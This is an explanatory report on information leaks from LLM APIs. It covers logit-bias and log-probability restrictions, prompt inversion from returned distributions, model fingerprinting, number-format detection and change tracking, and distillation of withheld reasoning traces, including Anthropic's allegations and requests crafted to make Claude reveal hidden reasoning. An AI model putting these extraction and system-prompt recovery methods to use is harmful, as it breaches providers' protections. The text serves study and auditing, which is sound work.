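OpenAI and Google restricted the combined use of logit bias and log probabilities without changing their models. OpenAI had imposed a similar restriction in 2023 on echo, a setting that returned the caller's prompt along with the model's answer. When used with log probabilities, echo gave a score for every token in the prompt, so one request was enough to find the probability the model assigned to a whole text. OpenAI stopped callers from using echo and log probabilities together but still allowed either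 one alone.

A caller could still score a text by sending its first token, then its first two, and so on, each time looking up the next token among the returned log probabilities. For a 200-token text, this requires sending about 20,000 tokens instead of 200, and it fails whenever the next token is not among those returned.

Carlini and colleagues proposed refusing any request that used both logit bias and log probabilities. OpenAI chose a milder version. Callers can still use both, but since 3 March 2024 the bias has affected only which token the service picks, and the log probabilities describe the model before the bias. Carlini and colleagues confirm the change in an appendix to their paper. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) does not mention it, although it records that OpenAI added log probabilities to its chat interface on 15 December 2023, the month the researchers reported the leak.

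Some customers discovered the change when their programs stopped working. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user had given a few tokens a bias of 100 so that only those tokens would appear among the top scores. After 3 March the bias still affected the answer but no longer affected the scores. In *Logit_bias not working as expected*, the model answered "B" as the bias required, but the scores were still highest for "The" or "Option", which would have begun a longer reply.

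The table shows what a caller learns under different rules by adding a bias of 10 to token C in the four-token example, at temperature 0. The service returns at most two log probabilities.

| Rule | Token returned | Log probabilities returned | How far C's logit is below A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores include the bias | C | C −0.001, A −7.501 | 2.5 |
| Bias allowed only without scores | C | none | at most 10 |
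| Scores exclude the bias | C | A −0.384, B −1.384 | between 2.3 and 10 |
| No bias allowed | A | A −0.384, B −1.384 | at least 2.3 |

(The lower limit of 2.3 comes from the probability left over after A and B, which C and D have to share.)

OpenAI's rule works only if the service also withholds the log probability of a chosen token that is not among the most likely ones. Otherwise a caller could force the model to write D and read D's original log probability, −4.384, from the answer.

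At about the same time, OpenAI began to return more scores. A user in *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?* reported that, as of 4 March 2024, callers could get the top 20 log probabilities instead of the top 5. This did not reopen the leak, because finding the width takes logits for thousands of tokens per prompt, and 20 are far too few when the caller can no longer choose which tokens they belong to.

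The extra scores only partly replaced what honest callers had lost. A program that sorts headlines may need to compare the scores of "Arts" and "Sports", even if the model is more likely to begin its answer with another word. Callers used to be able to use logit bias to get both labels into the returned scores. In *Logprobs for specific tokens, not just top tokens*, a user asks OpenAI for a way to request the scores of chosen labels. Callers can now get those scores only when the labels are among the top 20. They can make this more likely by telling the model to answer with only a label.

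Callers can also estimate the comparison from repeated answers. In the four-token example, a caller can compare only C and D by giving both a bias of 10 and drawing at T = 1. C comes up in about 82 per cent of draws, and 128 draws would typically give its share to within 3 or 4 percentage points, whereas the old interface gave it exactly in one answer.

The change also made logit bias harder to check. *Can We Detect When Logit Bias Affects Output?*, a later thread, notes that callers can no longer see a bias's effect in the log probabilities. If a banned word doesn't appear, they cannot easily tell whether the ban worked or the model would not have produced it anyway. Imitating fine-tuning still works because it needs only the chosen tokens.

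Carlini and colleagues report that Google's response came after a 90-day disclosure period, but they do not say how its interface enforced the limit. Google and OpenAI have since restricted log probabilities further on some newer models. OpenAI does not return them for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and users in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* report that Google's cloud service stopped returning them for two Gemini models.

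### What the remaining route costs

A caller can still recover logits from the tokens OpenAI's API returns, because the bias affects which token is chosen. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the restriction does not make their attack impossible, and estimate that having both logit bias and log probabilities makes it about ten times cheaper. They paid $200 to find the width of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Multiplying that by ten gives $2,000, but no one has reported paying that much.

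The real increase could be larger. Their most token-efficient attack, which made the model repeat one token, used as few as 0.45 tokens per logit. Without scores, a caller learns only which token scored highest, so the repetitions reveal nothing about the others. At 3.7 queries per logit and nine tokens per query, the attack would use about 33 tokens per logit, or 74 times as many. At that rate, a cost of $200 would rise to nearly $15,000.

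The attack would also take longer. The researchers needed up to 40 million queries to find the width of each gpt-3.5-turbo model. At 10,000 queries a minute, that would take just under three days, and ten times as many would take four weeks. The provider would have more time to notice, and might replace the model before the caller finished.

Finlayson and colleagues thought OpenAI was relying on this inefficiency, but did not think the leak needed fixing. They argued that knowing the width does not let a competitor rebuild the last layer exactly or improve its own model. They also argued that access to all the logits lets customers check what they are paying for. If the logits for a fixed prompt change but the pattern set by the last layer stays the same, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained part of the model. If the pattern changes too, the provider has probably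 retrained the whole model. The restrictions of March 2024 also made these checks more expensive, because a customer auditing a model needs the same logits as someone trying to copy its last layer.

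## What returned log probabilities reveal about prompts and models

OpenAI's March 2024 rule stops callers from using logit bias to bring hidden tokens into the returned scores, but for many models the API still returns up to 20 log probabilities at each position. These log probabilities depend on everything in the model's context, including instructions the caller cannot see, and on the parameters and number format the provider uses. Researchers have used them to recover hidden prompts, identify models and detect when a provider changes a model.

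### From one distribution back to the prompt

A business may place a hidden prompt before each customer's message. Two different prompts might both lead the model to begin its answer with "Sure", yet give different probabilities to the thousands of tokens it was unlikely to choose. Morris, Zhao and colleagues tested how far into a text such differences last in *Language Model Inversion* (2023). They replaced one word in the first sentence of each of 100 Wikipedia passages with a synonym and compared the model's probabilities for later tokens. Far from the changed word, the likely tokens had almost the same probabilities. But many of the stored probabilities still differed in some of their bits, because much of the information about the earlier word was in the probabilities of unlikely tokens.

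A full list of probabilities is more than large enough to encode a prompt. The list takes up 512,000 bits for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens at 16 bits per number, while a 64-token prompt takes up at most about 960 bits.

To read the prompt back, Morris and colleagues trained a second model, called an inverter, in three steps:

1. They gathered 2.33 million prompts from public collections, ran them through Llama 2 7B, an open model, and recorded the log probabilities of all 32,000 possible next tokens.
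2. They cut each list into 42 blocks of 768 numbers. A small network turned each block into a vector like those that represent words inside T5, an open model with 222 million parameters.
3. They trained T5 to read the 42 vectors and write the original prompt.

On prompts held out from training, the inverter recovered 27 per cent exactly. It scored 78 out of 100 on token F1, which combines the share of recovered tokens that were correct with the share of the true tokens that were recovered. It scored 59 out of 100 on BLEU, which compares runs of tokens. For the chat version of Llama 2, it recovered 23 per cent of prompts exactly and scored 76 on token F1 and 58 on BLEU. None of 20 messages urging the chat model to reveal its prompt recovered any prompt exactly.

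Many of the inexact recoveries had the right structure but the wrong names. A question about John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* and the Nobel Prize was recovered as one about J.D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer Prize. The inverter also worked less well on unfamiliar material, recovering only 8 per cent of programming prompts exactly from the chat model. An inverter trained on the 7-billion-parameter chat model had an F1 score of 44 when used on the 13-billion-parameter one.

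### Truncation and sampling as defences

Morris and colleagues then gave the inverter only part of the distribution. The probabilities of the most likely tokens were the most useful, but the inverter recovered prompts poorly until it had almost all 32,000 values. Top-p and top-k sampling also protected the prompt unless the settings kept nearly the whole distribution. These results suggest that 20 log probabilities from one position reveal little of a prompt.

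Changing the temperature also reduced recovery, which was best at T = 1. That result probably overstates how much temperature protects the prompt, because the inverter appears to have been trained only on distributions at T = 1. A caller who knows the temperature can undo its effect. At T = 2, the log probabilities are half the logits minus a constant, so doubling them restores the original differences between logits.

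If the service returns only a randomly drawn token, a caller can estimate the probabilities by counting draws, but the estimates are noisy and unlikely tokens almost never appear. In a simulated API, Morris and colleagues got useful distributions with fewer queries by setting the temperature to zero and finding each token's logit through binary search on its logit bias.

"Language Model Inversion" concludes that the only foolproof defence is to return text alone and fix the temperature at zero. However, if the service still accepts logit bias, the paper's own binary search can recover the probabilities from that text. A provider that wants to hide the distribution must therefore remove the logit bias setting too, and even then the text may reveal some of the prompt.

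### Using several steps of a reply

A model's first token may depend very little on some parts of the prompt. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives its inverter the distributions from many steps of the reply. In one of the paper's examples, the inverter could not recover the word "afraid" in the prompt until the reply reached the word "fear".

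Sixteen full distributions from Llama 2 contain 512,000 numbers, too many for the inverter to read conveniently. Nazir and colleagues shortened them without losing information, using the fact that a model's logits can vary in only as many directions as its hidden width. The toy model used earlier, with four tokens and a width of 2, shows how. For its three prompts, the logits of B, C and D relative to A were:

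| Prompt | B | C | D | 2C − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −2.5 | −4 | −4 |
| 2 | −2 | −3.5 | −5 | −5 |
| 3 | −3 | −6 | −9 | −9 |

D is always twice C minus B, so the inverter can do without it. It doesn't need to know the rule either, because B and C already contain everything in the hidden vector. For Llama 2 7B, with a width of 4,096, the same step replaces 32,000 numbers with about 4,100. (Nazir and colleagues kept 100 more tokens than the width and chose them at random, since some sets of tokens are nearly redundant.)

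This also reduces the number of log probabilities a caller must collect. For gpt-3.5-turbo, Nazir and colleagues put the number at about 4,600 per step instead of 100,277, so 21 steps would require fewer log probabilities than one step did before. They call the method prompt inversion from logprob sequences (PILS).

The next table gives the percentage of prompts to Llama 2 Chat that each method recovered exactly. The dialogue prompts come from a collection that Anthropic made to train helpful and harmless assistants.

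| Method | Prompts like the training set | Programming prompts | Dialogue prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model, best wording | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inverter that reads only text | 21.1 | 16.9 | 1.2 |
| Inverter with one distribution (Morris and colleagues) | 23.4 | 8.2 | 6.6 |
| PILS with 64 steps | 51.1 | 60.5 | 13.0 |

The improvement came from the extra steps, since PILS with one step recovered 24.3 per cent of the first group, about the same as the earlier inverter. The largest reported gain was on programming prompts, from 17 per cent with a method that uses only text to 60 per cent with PILS. The text-only method had already done twice as well on those prompts as the inverter with one distribution.

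Hidden system messages, the instructions that businesses most want to protect, were much harder to recover. On two collections of these messages, PILS had F1 scores of 38 and 34, which rose to 51 and 44 after further training on 50 examples from each. Nazir and colleagues suggest that chat models are trained not to reveal them.

An inverter also has to be trained for a particular model. One trained on Llama 2 had an F1 score of 38 on Mistral 7B, compared with 61 for the inverter that reads text. Training a new one for a closed model, using two million prompts with 16 steps each and 4,600 log probabilities per step, would require about 147 billion values. At four values per call and the price per call that Finlayson and colleagues assumed for gpt-3.5-turbo, collecting them would cost more than $180,000, though an attacker might manage with fewer prompts.

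Nazir and colleagues note that removing logit bias would prevent the attack. OpenAI separated bias from scores, which only slows the attack, because a caller can still find each missing value by binary search.

### The space of outputs as a signature

The rule that D equals 2C − B comes from the toy model's last layer, and another model with the same vocabulary and width would almost certainly have a different rule. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096 has about 96,000 such rules, which together define the set of outputs it can produce. Finlayson and colleagues call this set the model's image and treat it as a signature.

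To test whether a model produced some output, researchers look for a combination of that model's known outputs that matches it. If the best combination leaves almost no error, the output fits the model's signature. They tried this on Pythia-70M, a small open model whose developers published copies saved at many points in training. An output from the copy saved at step 120,000 fitted that copy but not the ones saved just before and after it, or any similar model they tested.

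The same test can distinguish the kinds of update mentioned earlier. Suppose a customer of the toy service sends prompt 1 every week and gets −1, −2.5 and −4. If the service instead returns −2, −3.5 and −5 one week, the new values still follow the rule, which points to a new hidden prompt or a change below the last layer. If it returns −1, −2.5 and −3.7, the last layer has changed, because the rule gives −4 for D. Finlayson and colleagues thought it might also be possible to recognise LoRA, a low-compute kind of fine-tuning that changes the parameters in only a few directions, but left the method for later work.

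They suggest using signatures to catch a company that sells access to an open model in violation of its licence. A hidden prompt would not disguise the model, because it doesn't change the last layer. A match is therefore strong evidence, but a mismatch proves little, since even slight fine-tuning would change the signature.

Recording a signature is the expensive part because it takes the same logits as copying the last layer, which they priced at $512. After that, working out any new output takes about 800 calls and costs less than a cent. A check takes slightly more calls, because the first 4,096 logits only determine what the others should be, and the customer must measure some of those others to see whether they match. Under OpenAI's later rule, a check would take about 15,000 calls and cost around 8 cents, assuming the 3.7 queries per logit that Carlini and colleagues needed when they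 saw only tokens. The customer would still need a signature recorded beforehand.

Finlayson and colleagues also used the outputs to estimate the width of gpt-3.5-turbo. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 distributions from version 0125. The singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650, which suggests a width of about that size. The team instead guessed 4,096, because widths are often powers of two and corrupted outputs would raise the measured width. About 500 corrupted outputs would explain the difference.

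The guess of 4,096 is weaker than the measurement, because a width of 4,608 (9 × 512) would fit the data without supposing that one output in twelve was corrupted. The exact widths that Carlini and colleagues withheld were for other versions of gpt-3.5-turbo. Finlayson and colleagues inferred from a width of 4,096 that the model used about 7 billion parameters for each token, as open models of that width do, though the total could be much larger if it used only some of its parameters at a time.

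### The number format of the logits

Computers can store logits in several formats. FP32 uses 32 bits for each number, while BF16 uses 16 and is less precise but faster to compute with. Providers seldom say which format they use. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2026) showed that a caller can often identify the format from the log probabilities returned in a single answer.

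The API usually returns log probabilities as 32-bit numbers, so their format does not directly reveal the precision of the logits. But each log probability is a logit minus the same constant, so if the logits came from a coarse grid, adding the right constant to all the log probabilities puts them back on such a grid.

Suppose a number format can store only multiples of 0.5, and two services each return four log probabilities. The first service has the logits from the four-token example used throughout. The second has the same logits, except that B's is 2.25 instead of 2.0.

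| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First service, log probabilities | −0.384 | −1.384 | −2.884 | −4.384 |
| After adding 0.384 | 0.0 | −1.0 | −2.5 | −4.0 |
| Second service, log probabilities | −0.453 | −1.203 | −2.953 | −4.453 |
| After adding 0.453 | 0.0 | −0.75 | −2.5 | −4.0 |

All four values from the first service are on the grid, so its logits could be in this format. The second service's B is off the grid. Any other shift that keeps A on the grid also moves B by a multiple of 0.5, so B will always end in .25 or .75, and the second service must use a finer format.

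In the first case the true shift is 3.384, but 0.384 works equally well. The test can therefore find a format that fits without recovering the logits.

Real formats have finer spacing for small numbers than for large ones, so a caller has to try many shifts. BF16 has 65,536 possible values. The caller tries each as the first logit, calculates the shift, and rejects it as soon as adding it to another log probability gives a number BF16 can't store. In an example from the post *precision extraction*, a shift of 3.137399 turns −1.012399 into 2.125 and −2.371774 into 0.765625, both of which BF16 can store. The program allows an error of 0.00001 for rounding and tries the coarsest formats first. If none fits, it reports FP32. The search takes milliseconds.

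Twenty values are usually enough because an accidental fit is very unlikely. A BF16 number has about a 1 in 32 chance of also fitting the coarser of two common 8-bit formats, so the chance that all 20 would fit is about 1 in 10^30. The two 8-bit formats are harder to tell apart, and in simulations the method misidentified the finer one as the coarser in 11 per cent of cases. For example, the finer format can store 1.625, 0.625, −0.75 and −1.0, but adding 1.375 to each gives 3.0, 2.0, 0.625 and 0.375, which the coarser format can also store.

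Zhang and colleagues sent 100 simple prompts to each of ten commercial models and collected 20 log probabilities per prompt.

| Format found | Prompts that agreed | Models |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 100% | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo; both Gemini 2.0 models tested (Flash and Flash-Lite) |
| BF16 | 100% | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini |
| BF16 | 98% | GPT-4.1 nano |
| BF16 | 97% | GPT-4o |

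The researchers could not verify these results independently. The BF16 findings are more reliable, since higher-precision numbers would almost never fit the BF16 grid by chance. "FP32" means only that no coarser format fit, which could also happen if the service stored logits in BF16 and then scaled them at higher precision. The method also cannot identify the format of the model's other layers.

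Zhang and colleagues consider this a minor leak and say that random noise would prevent it. The noise would have to be large enough to hide the grid, whose spacing in BF16 is 0.0078 just above 1 and 0.125 just above 16. It would also have to stay the same when a caller repeated a prompt.

### Detecting an unannounced change

A customer can check whether a model has changed without knowing its signature or number format. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", ask for one token, and record the returned log probabilities. Because the numbers vary slightly between requests, the researchers collect several answers from each of two periods, average each token's log probability within each period, and take the mean difference between the averages.

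Suppose the averages for A and B were −0.384 and −1.384 last month and are −0.404 and −1.334 now. The absolute differences are 0.020 and 0.050, with a mean of 0.035. To test whether this exceeds ordinary variation, the program repeatedly shuffles all the answers into two random groups and calculates the mean difference between them. If random groups rarely differ by as much as 0.035, the model has probably changed.

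Chauvin and colleagues tested this on 290 altered copies of five open models. They fine-tuned some copies on as little as one example, removed a small share of the weights from others, or added noise to the parameters. They compared their method with one that scores answers to 100 multiple-choice algebra questions and another that compares the wording of replies to 25 prompts. The second column gives the chance that a method rates a changed model as more different than an unchanged one; guessing would give 0.5. The costs assume hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices.

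| Method | Chance of ranking correctly | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Wording of replies | 0.670 | $146 |

Testing with algebra questions came fairly close to using log probabilities overall but missed smaller changes. It reliably detected the removal of about 6 per cent of a model's weights, whereas log probabilities revealed the removal of 0.1 per cent.

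The researchers then checked 189 commercial endpoints (each one model as served by one provider) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights, where customers might expect more stability. None of the changes was confirmed, because two of the providers they contacted said they could not share details and two did not answer. To avoid false alarms, the researchers counted a change only if log probabilities moved by more than 1.0 on average, nearly 30 times the difference in the example above. They flagged no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, but smaller changes there could have gone undetected.

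A change in the returned log probabilities doesn't show whether the provider retrained the model, stored its weights with fewer bits, or moved it to different hardware.

### A leak or a check on the provider

OpenAI and Google treated access to logits as a security problem, while Finlayson and colleagues defended it as a way for customers to hold providers to account. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists limits on disclosed information among the ways a dishonest provider could avoid detection, and gives the restrictions that followed the logit-bias research as an example.

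A service can protect its model's last layer and still let customers notice changes if it refuses to apply logit bias to the log probabilities it returns. Recording a model's signature takes as many logits as copying the last layer, but Chauvin and colleagues' check needs only the 5 to 20 log probabilities that an API returns without any bias. Those few scores still reveal details such as the number format, but these are of little use to a competitor.

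Removing the log probability field altogether protects somewhat more but harms customers much more, partly because they must then check from text alone which model they are getting. Cai and colleagues studied substitution, in which a provider charges for one model and serves a cheaper one, such as a quantised copy that stores each weight in 8 bits. They trained classifiers to distinguish the text of four open models from that of their quantised copies, but accuracy was between 48 and 52 per cent, no better than guessing. The originals and copies also scored similarly on standard tests. A statistical comparison of replies detected substitution for some larger models, but not when the provider used the substitute for only 20 per cent of requests.

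Log probabilities gave the strongest evidence of any software check Cai and colleagues examined, but they had weaknesses. To confirm which model a provider is serving, a customer needs a trusted copy for comparison, which is impossible to get for a closed model. Even the right model gives slightly different log probabilities on different hardware. A dishonest provider could also recognise the test, which would be easy with a one-letter prompt repeated every hour. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that such a provider could send unusual queries to the model it claims to serve and everything else to a cheaper one.

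Providers can make such checks more expensive without removing the log probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when accessed through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers. Chauvin and colleagues' one-token requests then failed on OpenRouter but still worked on OpenAI's own API. Only 164 of the 710 OpenRouter endpoints that answered the researchers' test returned log probabilities.

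If the service doesn't return log probabilities but allows sampling at a fixed temperature, a customer can estimate them by counting random draws. For token A, which has a probability of 0.681, reducing the typical error in the log probability to 0.01 takes about 4,700 draws. Chauvin and colleagues used ten answers from each period in their tests.

Cai and colleagues propose a different check, in which the provider runs the model inside a protected part of the processor that can certify which program and weights it has loaded. In their test with 64 simultaneous requests, the model produced about 3 per cent fewer tokens per second under this arrangement. The check would keep the logits private and would work even against a provider that recognised test queries, but customers can use it only if the provider agrees to install it.

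## Withheld reasoning and copying from text

The restrictions described so far mostly remove numbers from an answer. With reasoning models, providers also remove text, often most of what the model wrote. A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers, and researchers call this text a reasoning trace or chain of thought. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) includes traces for a schoolbook problem. Betty wants a wallet that costs $100 and has half the money. Her parents give her $15, and her grandparents give her twice as much as her parents. In the trace, the model calculates that she starts with $50, has $65 after her parents' gift and $95 after her grandparents' gift, so she needs $5 more.

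A rival who wants to train a model by distillation gains little from a bare answer such as "$5". The new model (the student) usually learns to predict the text of the old one (the teacher) token by token, so a reasoning trace teaches it every step as well as the result. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) cites findings that as few as 1,000 good traces greatly improve a student's mathematics.

### Removal, summaries and encrypted blocks

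When OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it hid the model's reasoning and showed users a summary instead. In its announcement, OpenAI cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning among its reasons. It argued that monitoring works only if the model can reason freely, so it did not want to train the reasoning to be presentable. It also did not want to show users reasoning that had not been trained this way.

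A provider can withhold a reasoning trace by returning only the answer, as Claude Opus 4.7 does unless the caller asks for a summary of its thinking, or by having a model write a summary that leaves out much of the detail. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) found that summaries from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini had a median length of 592 tokens, roughly a quarter of the length of the hidden trace. In one example, the model had to find the number k that makes two vectors parallel. The summary listed the steps the model would take but contained none of the calculations, while the final answer showed the full working and gave k = −1/3.

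The provider can also return the trace in a form that the caller can send back but not read. A model working on a task over many turns, for example by running commands and looking at the results, may need its earlier reasoning to continue. OpenAI returns encrypted reasoning items for this purpose, and Anthropic returns a "thinking signature", which its API uses to look up the raw reasoning on the next request.

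According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the signature is there "to mitigate the risk of unauthorized distillation". It adds that Claude now summarises its reasoning before responding, which makes stolen transcripts less useful for training. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) describes the summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as a defence against distillation that still gives users some view of how the model reached its answer.

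### Anthropic's allegations

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude's capabilities by generating over 16 million exchanges (requests with their answers) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax.

Only some of this traffic was aimed at reasoning traces. Anthropic says that DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and that Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's traces in a later phase of its campaign. It lists MiniMax's targets as agentic coding (programming in which the model takes many actions by itself) and tool use, both of which are largely visible in what Claude does. On these figures, MiniMax's campaign accounted for nearly four-fifths of the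 exchanges.

Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter to two US senators dated 10 June. It alleged that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. Avcioglu (2026) reports in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of illicitly accessing Claude AI model* that the alleged campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June.

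By September, Anthropic had accused seven Chinese laboratories. The table gives Anthropic's figures for the five laboratories whose exchanges it counted. The periods differ in length, and Alibaba's overlaps with the period in the June letter.

| Company accused | Period in 2026 | Exchanges alleged by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
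| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

Anthropic alleges that Alibaba made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer and used the transcripts to help train three versions of Qwen. It also says that SenseTime bought transcripts from resellers, who had recorded their own customers' conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax ran a reselling service through a shell company. Limiting what each account may request does little to stop a company from buying transcripts of other customers' conversations.

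Alibaba had not responded to the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, when the paper reported on the June letter. The report, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of a SenseTime research institute, who called the allegations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said that distillation is common throughout the industry. DeepSeek had disputed earlier claims that it trained on the outputs of American models. Music Business Worldwide reports Anthropic's accusation alongside lawsuits in which music publishers accuse Anthropic of copying song lyrics to train Claude. Anthropic defends the copying as fair use.

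Anthropic says it identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and, in some cases, information from other firms. It has published totals and descriptions but not the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the attributions. The number of exchanges also does not show how much the accused companies' models improved as a result.

### Protecting the trace with an input control

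A caller can still try to make the model repeat a reasoning trace that was withheld from the response. Anthropic reports that one laboratory sent over 12,000 requests, each using a different technique. Claude rejected the vast majority, but the laboratory then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek found a way to turn the returned signatures back into readable reasoning.

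Anthropic responded partly by limiting inputs. Since Claude Fable 5.1, new API accounts cannot alter the system prompt, tools or messages that come before Claude's reasoning in a multi-turn conversation. The reasoning was already encrypted, but attackers often changed the context around it to make Claude reveal it.

Like OpenAI's logit-bias rule, this remedy limits an input that callers were using to recover a withheld output. It also affects honest callers. A program that shortens a long conversation to save tokens, or changes the available tools halfway through a task, may have to start again without the earlier reasoning.

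### What a student learns from each kind of output

If a copier never obtains the reasoning trace, the protection depends on how much the copier's model can learn from the remaining text. Results from experiments in 2026 differed between mathematics problems and long tasks.

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov used DeepSeek-R1, an open model whose full reasoning traces are available, as the teacher. They collected its answers to 10,000 questions and made summaries in the style of a commercial API. They trained separate copies of two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on different parts of this material. They also tested reconstructed traces. Another model, trained on a weaker model's reasoning, generated these by writing plausible reasoning steps based on the teacher's revealed output.

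The table gives the students' accuracy in per cent. MATH500 contains competition mathematics, and JEEBench contains problems in physics, chemistry and mathematics.

| Training material | MATH500, Qwen | MATH500, Llama | JEEBench, Qwen | JEEBench, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 42.1 | 28.3 | 16.6 |
| Answers | 61.0 | 44.0 | 21.6 | 17.2 |
| Summaries and answers | 63.0 | 45.8 | 24.0 | 18.2 |
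| Traces reconstructed from answers | 66.4 | 44.8 | 29.7 | 16.3 |
| Traces reconstructed from summaries and answers | 71.8 | 50.2 | 36.3 | 24.2 |
| Full traces | 72.2 | 59.6 | 43.7 | 23.8 |

Training directly on summaries helped Llama slightly but left Qwen worse than before training. Training on full traces raised Qwen's JEEBench score by 15 points, and training on reconstructed traces raised it by 8. Withholding the traces therefore gave some protection, but a copier could recover much of the benefit by reconstructing them from the summaries. The gains did not extend to programming. Llama's score on a coding test fell from 13.1 to 9.8 per cent even when it trained on full traces.

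Zhang and colleagues then used GPT-5.4 mini as the teacher, whose traces they could not see. Qwen did very badly when trained on the teacher's summaries and answers, scoring 19.8 per cent on MATH500 and 1.6 per cent on JEEBench. When trained with reconstructed traces, it scored 73.2 and 31.6 per cent. Collecting the 10,000 answers and summaries cost $173.28.

Those scores were well above what Qwen achieved when trained directly on the weaker model's own traces (63.2 and 19.7 per cent), so the commercial model's outputs had helped. But Qwen did about as well or better when trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1, an open model that is about as good at these problems as GPT-5.4 mini. Anyone can collect R1's traces openly, so copying a closed model is most useful to someone who has no open model of similar strength.

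Long tasks give a copier more material to learn from. *CoT-Proxy* (Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano, 2026) trained two students, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B, to act as agents, which take many actions in turn to reach a goal. Before this training, both could reason well about single questions but failed at most long tasks. The two tests were AppWorld, which has 168 tasks that involve operating everyday apps, and SWE-bench Verified, which asks for fixes to 500 problems reported in software projects.

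The researchers trained the students on the teacher's actions alone, actions with short summaries of its reasoning, or actions with full reasoning traces. They also penalised changes in the students' behaviour on unrelated prompts, to preserve the students' existing skills. The first teacher was the open model Qwen3.6-27B. The second was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, for which they used the summaries its API returned. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

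| Teacher | Training material | AppWorld, 4B | AppWorld, 32B | SWE-bench, 4B | SWE-bench, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 7.3 | 11.5 | 2.7 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Actions | 17.9 | 25.4 | 5.5 | 14.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Actions and full traces | 29.2 | 27.8 | 3.9 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Actions and summaries | 34.5 | 29.8 | 15.1 | 21.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Actions | 35.1 | 44.4 | 18.0 | 27.8 |
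| GPT-5.6 Luna | Actions and summaries | 48.2 | 59.1 | 27.8 | 35.2 |

Students learned at least as much from the open teacher's summaries as from its full traces, although the summaries were at most about a quarter as long. The advantage of summaries was statistically significant only for the smaller student on SWE-bench. The SWE-bench results for GPT-5.6 Luna come from single runs with much more training data, so they don't show how much of the improvement was due to the better teacher.

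The two studies used summaries differently, which may explain why they seem to disagree about them. Zhang and colleagues trained students to produce the summary and then the answer. Kopiczko and colleagues left the student's reasoning section empty during training and placed the summary after it, as an explanation of the next action. In the tests, the student reasoned in its own way and never wrote a summary. When the researchers put the summaries inside the reasoning section, the smaller student's success rate on AppWorld fell from 34.5 to 23.4 per cent with the open teacher and from 48.2 to 33.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Luna.

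The tasks also differ in how much of the skill the output reveals. Most of the skill in solving a mathematics problem is reasoning, which a model can leave out of a short answer. But an agent has to reveal each action to the program that carries it out, and a student model that already reasons well may mainly need to learn which action to choose.

Withholding summaries as well would have removed only part of their benefit. Kopiczko and colleagues had a model explain each of the open teacher's actions without seeing the teacher's reasoning. After training on these explanations, the smaller student scored 29.0 per cent on AppWorld, compared with 17.9 per cent with actions alone and 34.5 per cent with real summaries. The explanations therefore provided about two-thirds of the gain from real summaries.

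Cutting a reasoning trace short can harm a student model more than removing it. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a student that learned to use websites completed 41.5 per cent of tasks after training on full traces and 33.6 per cent after training without them. It completed 31.0 per cent when each block of reasoning was cut to 500 characters, and 26.8 per cent when each was cut to 250. The paper suggests that the student learned to stop reasoning mid-thought. However, a copier who received truncated traces could delete them and do as well as if the provider had returned none.

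### Copying followed by reinforcement learning

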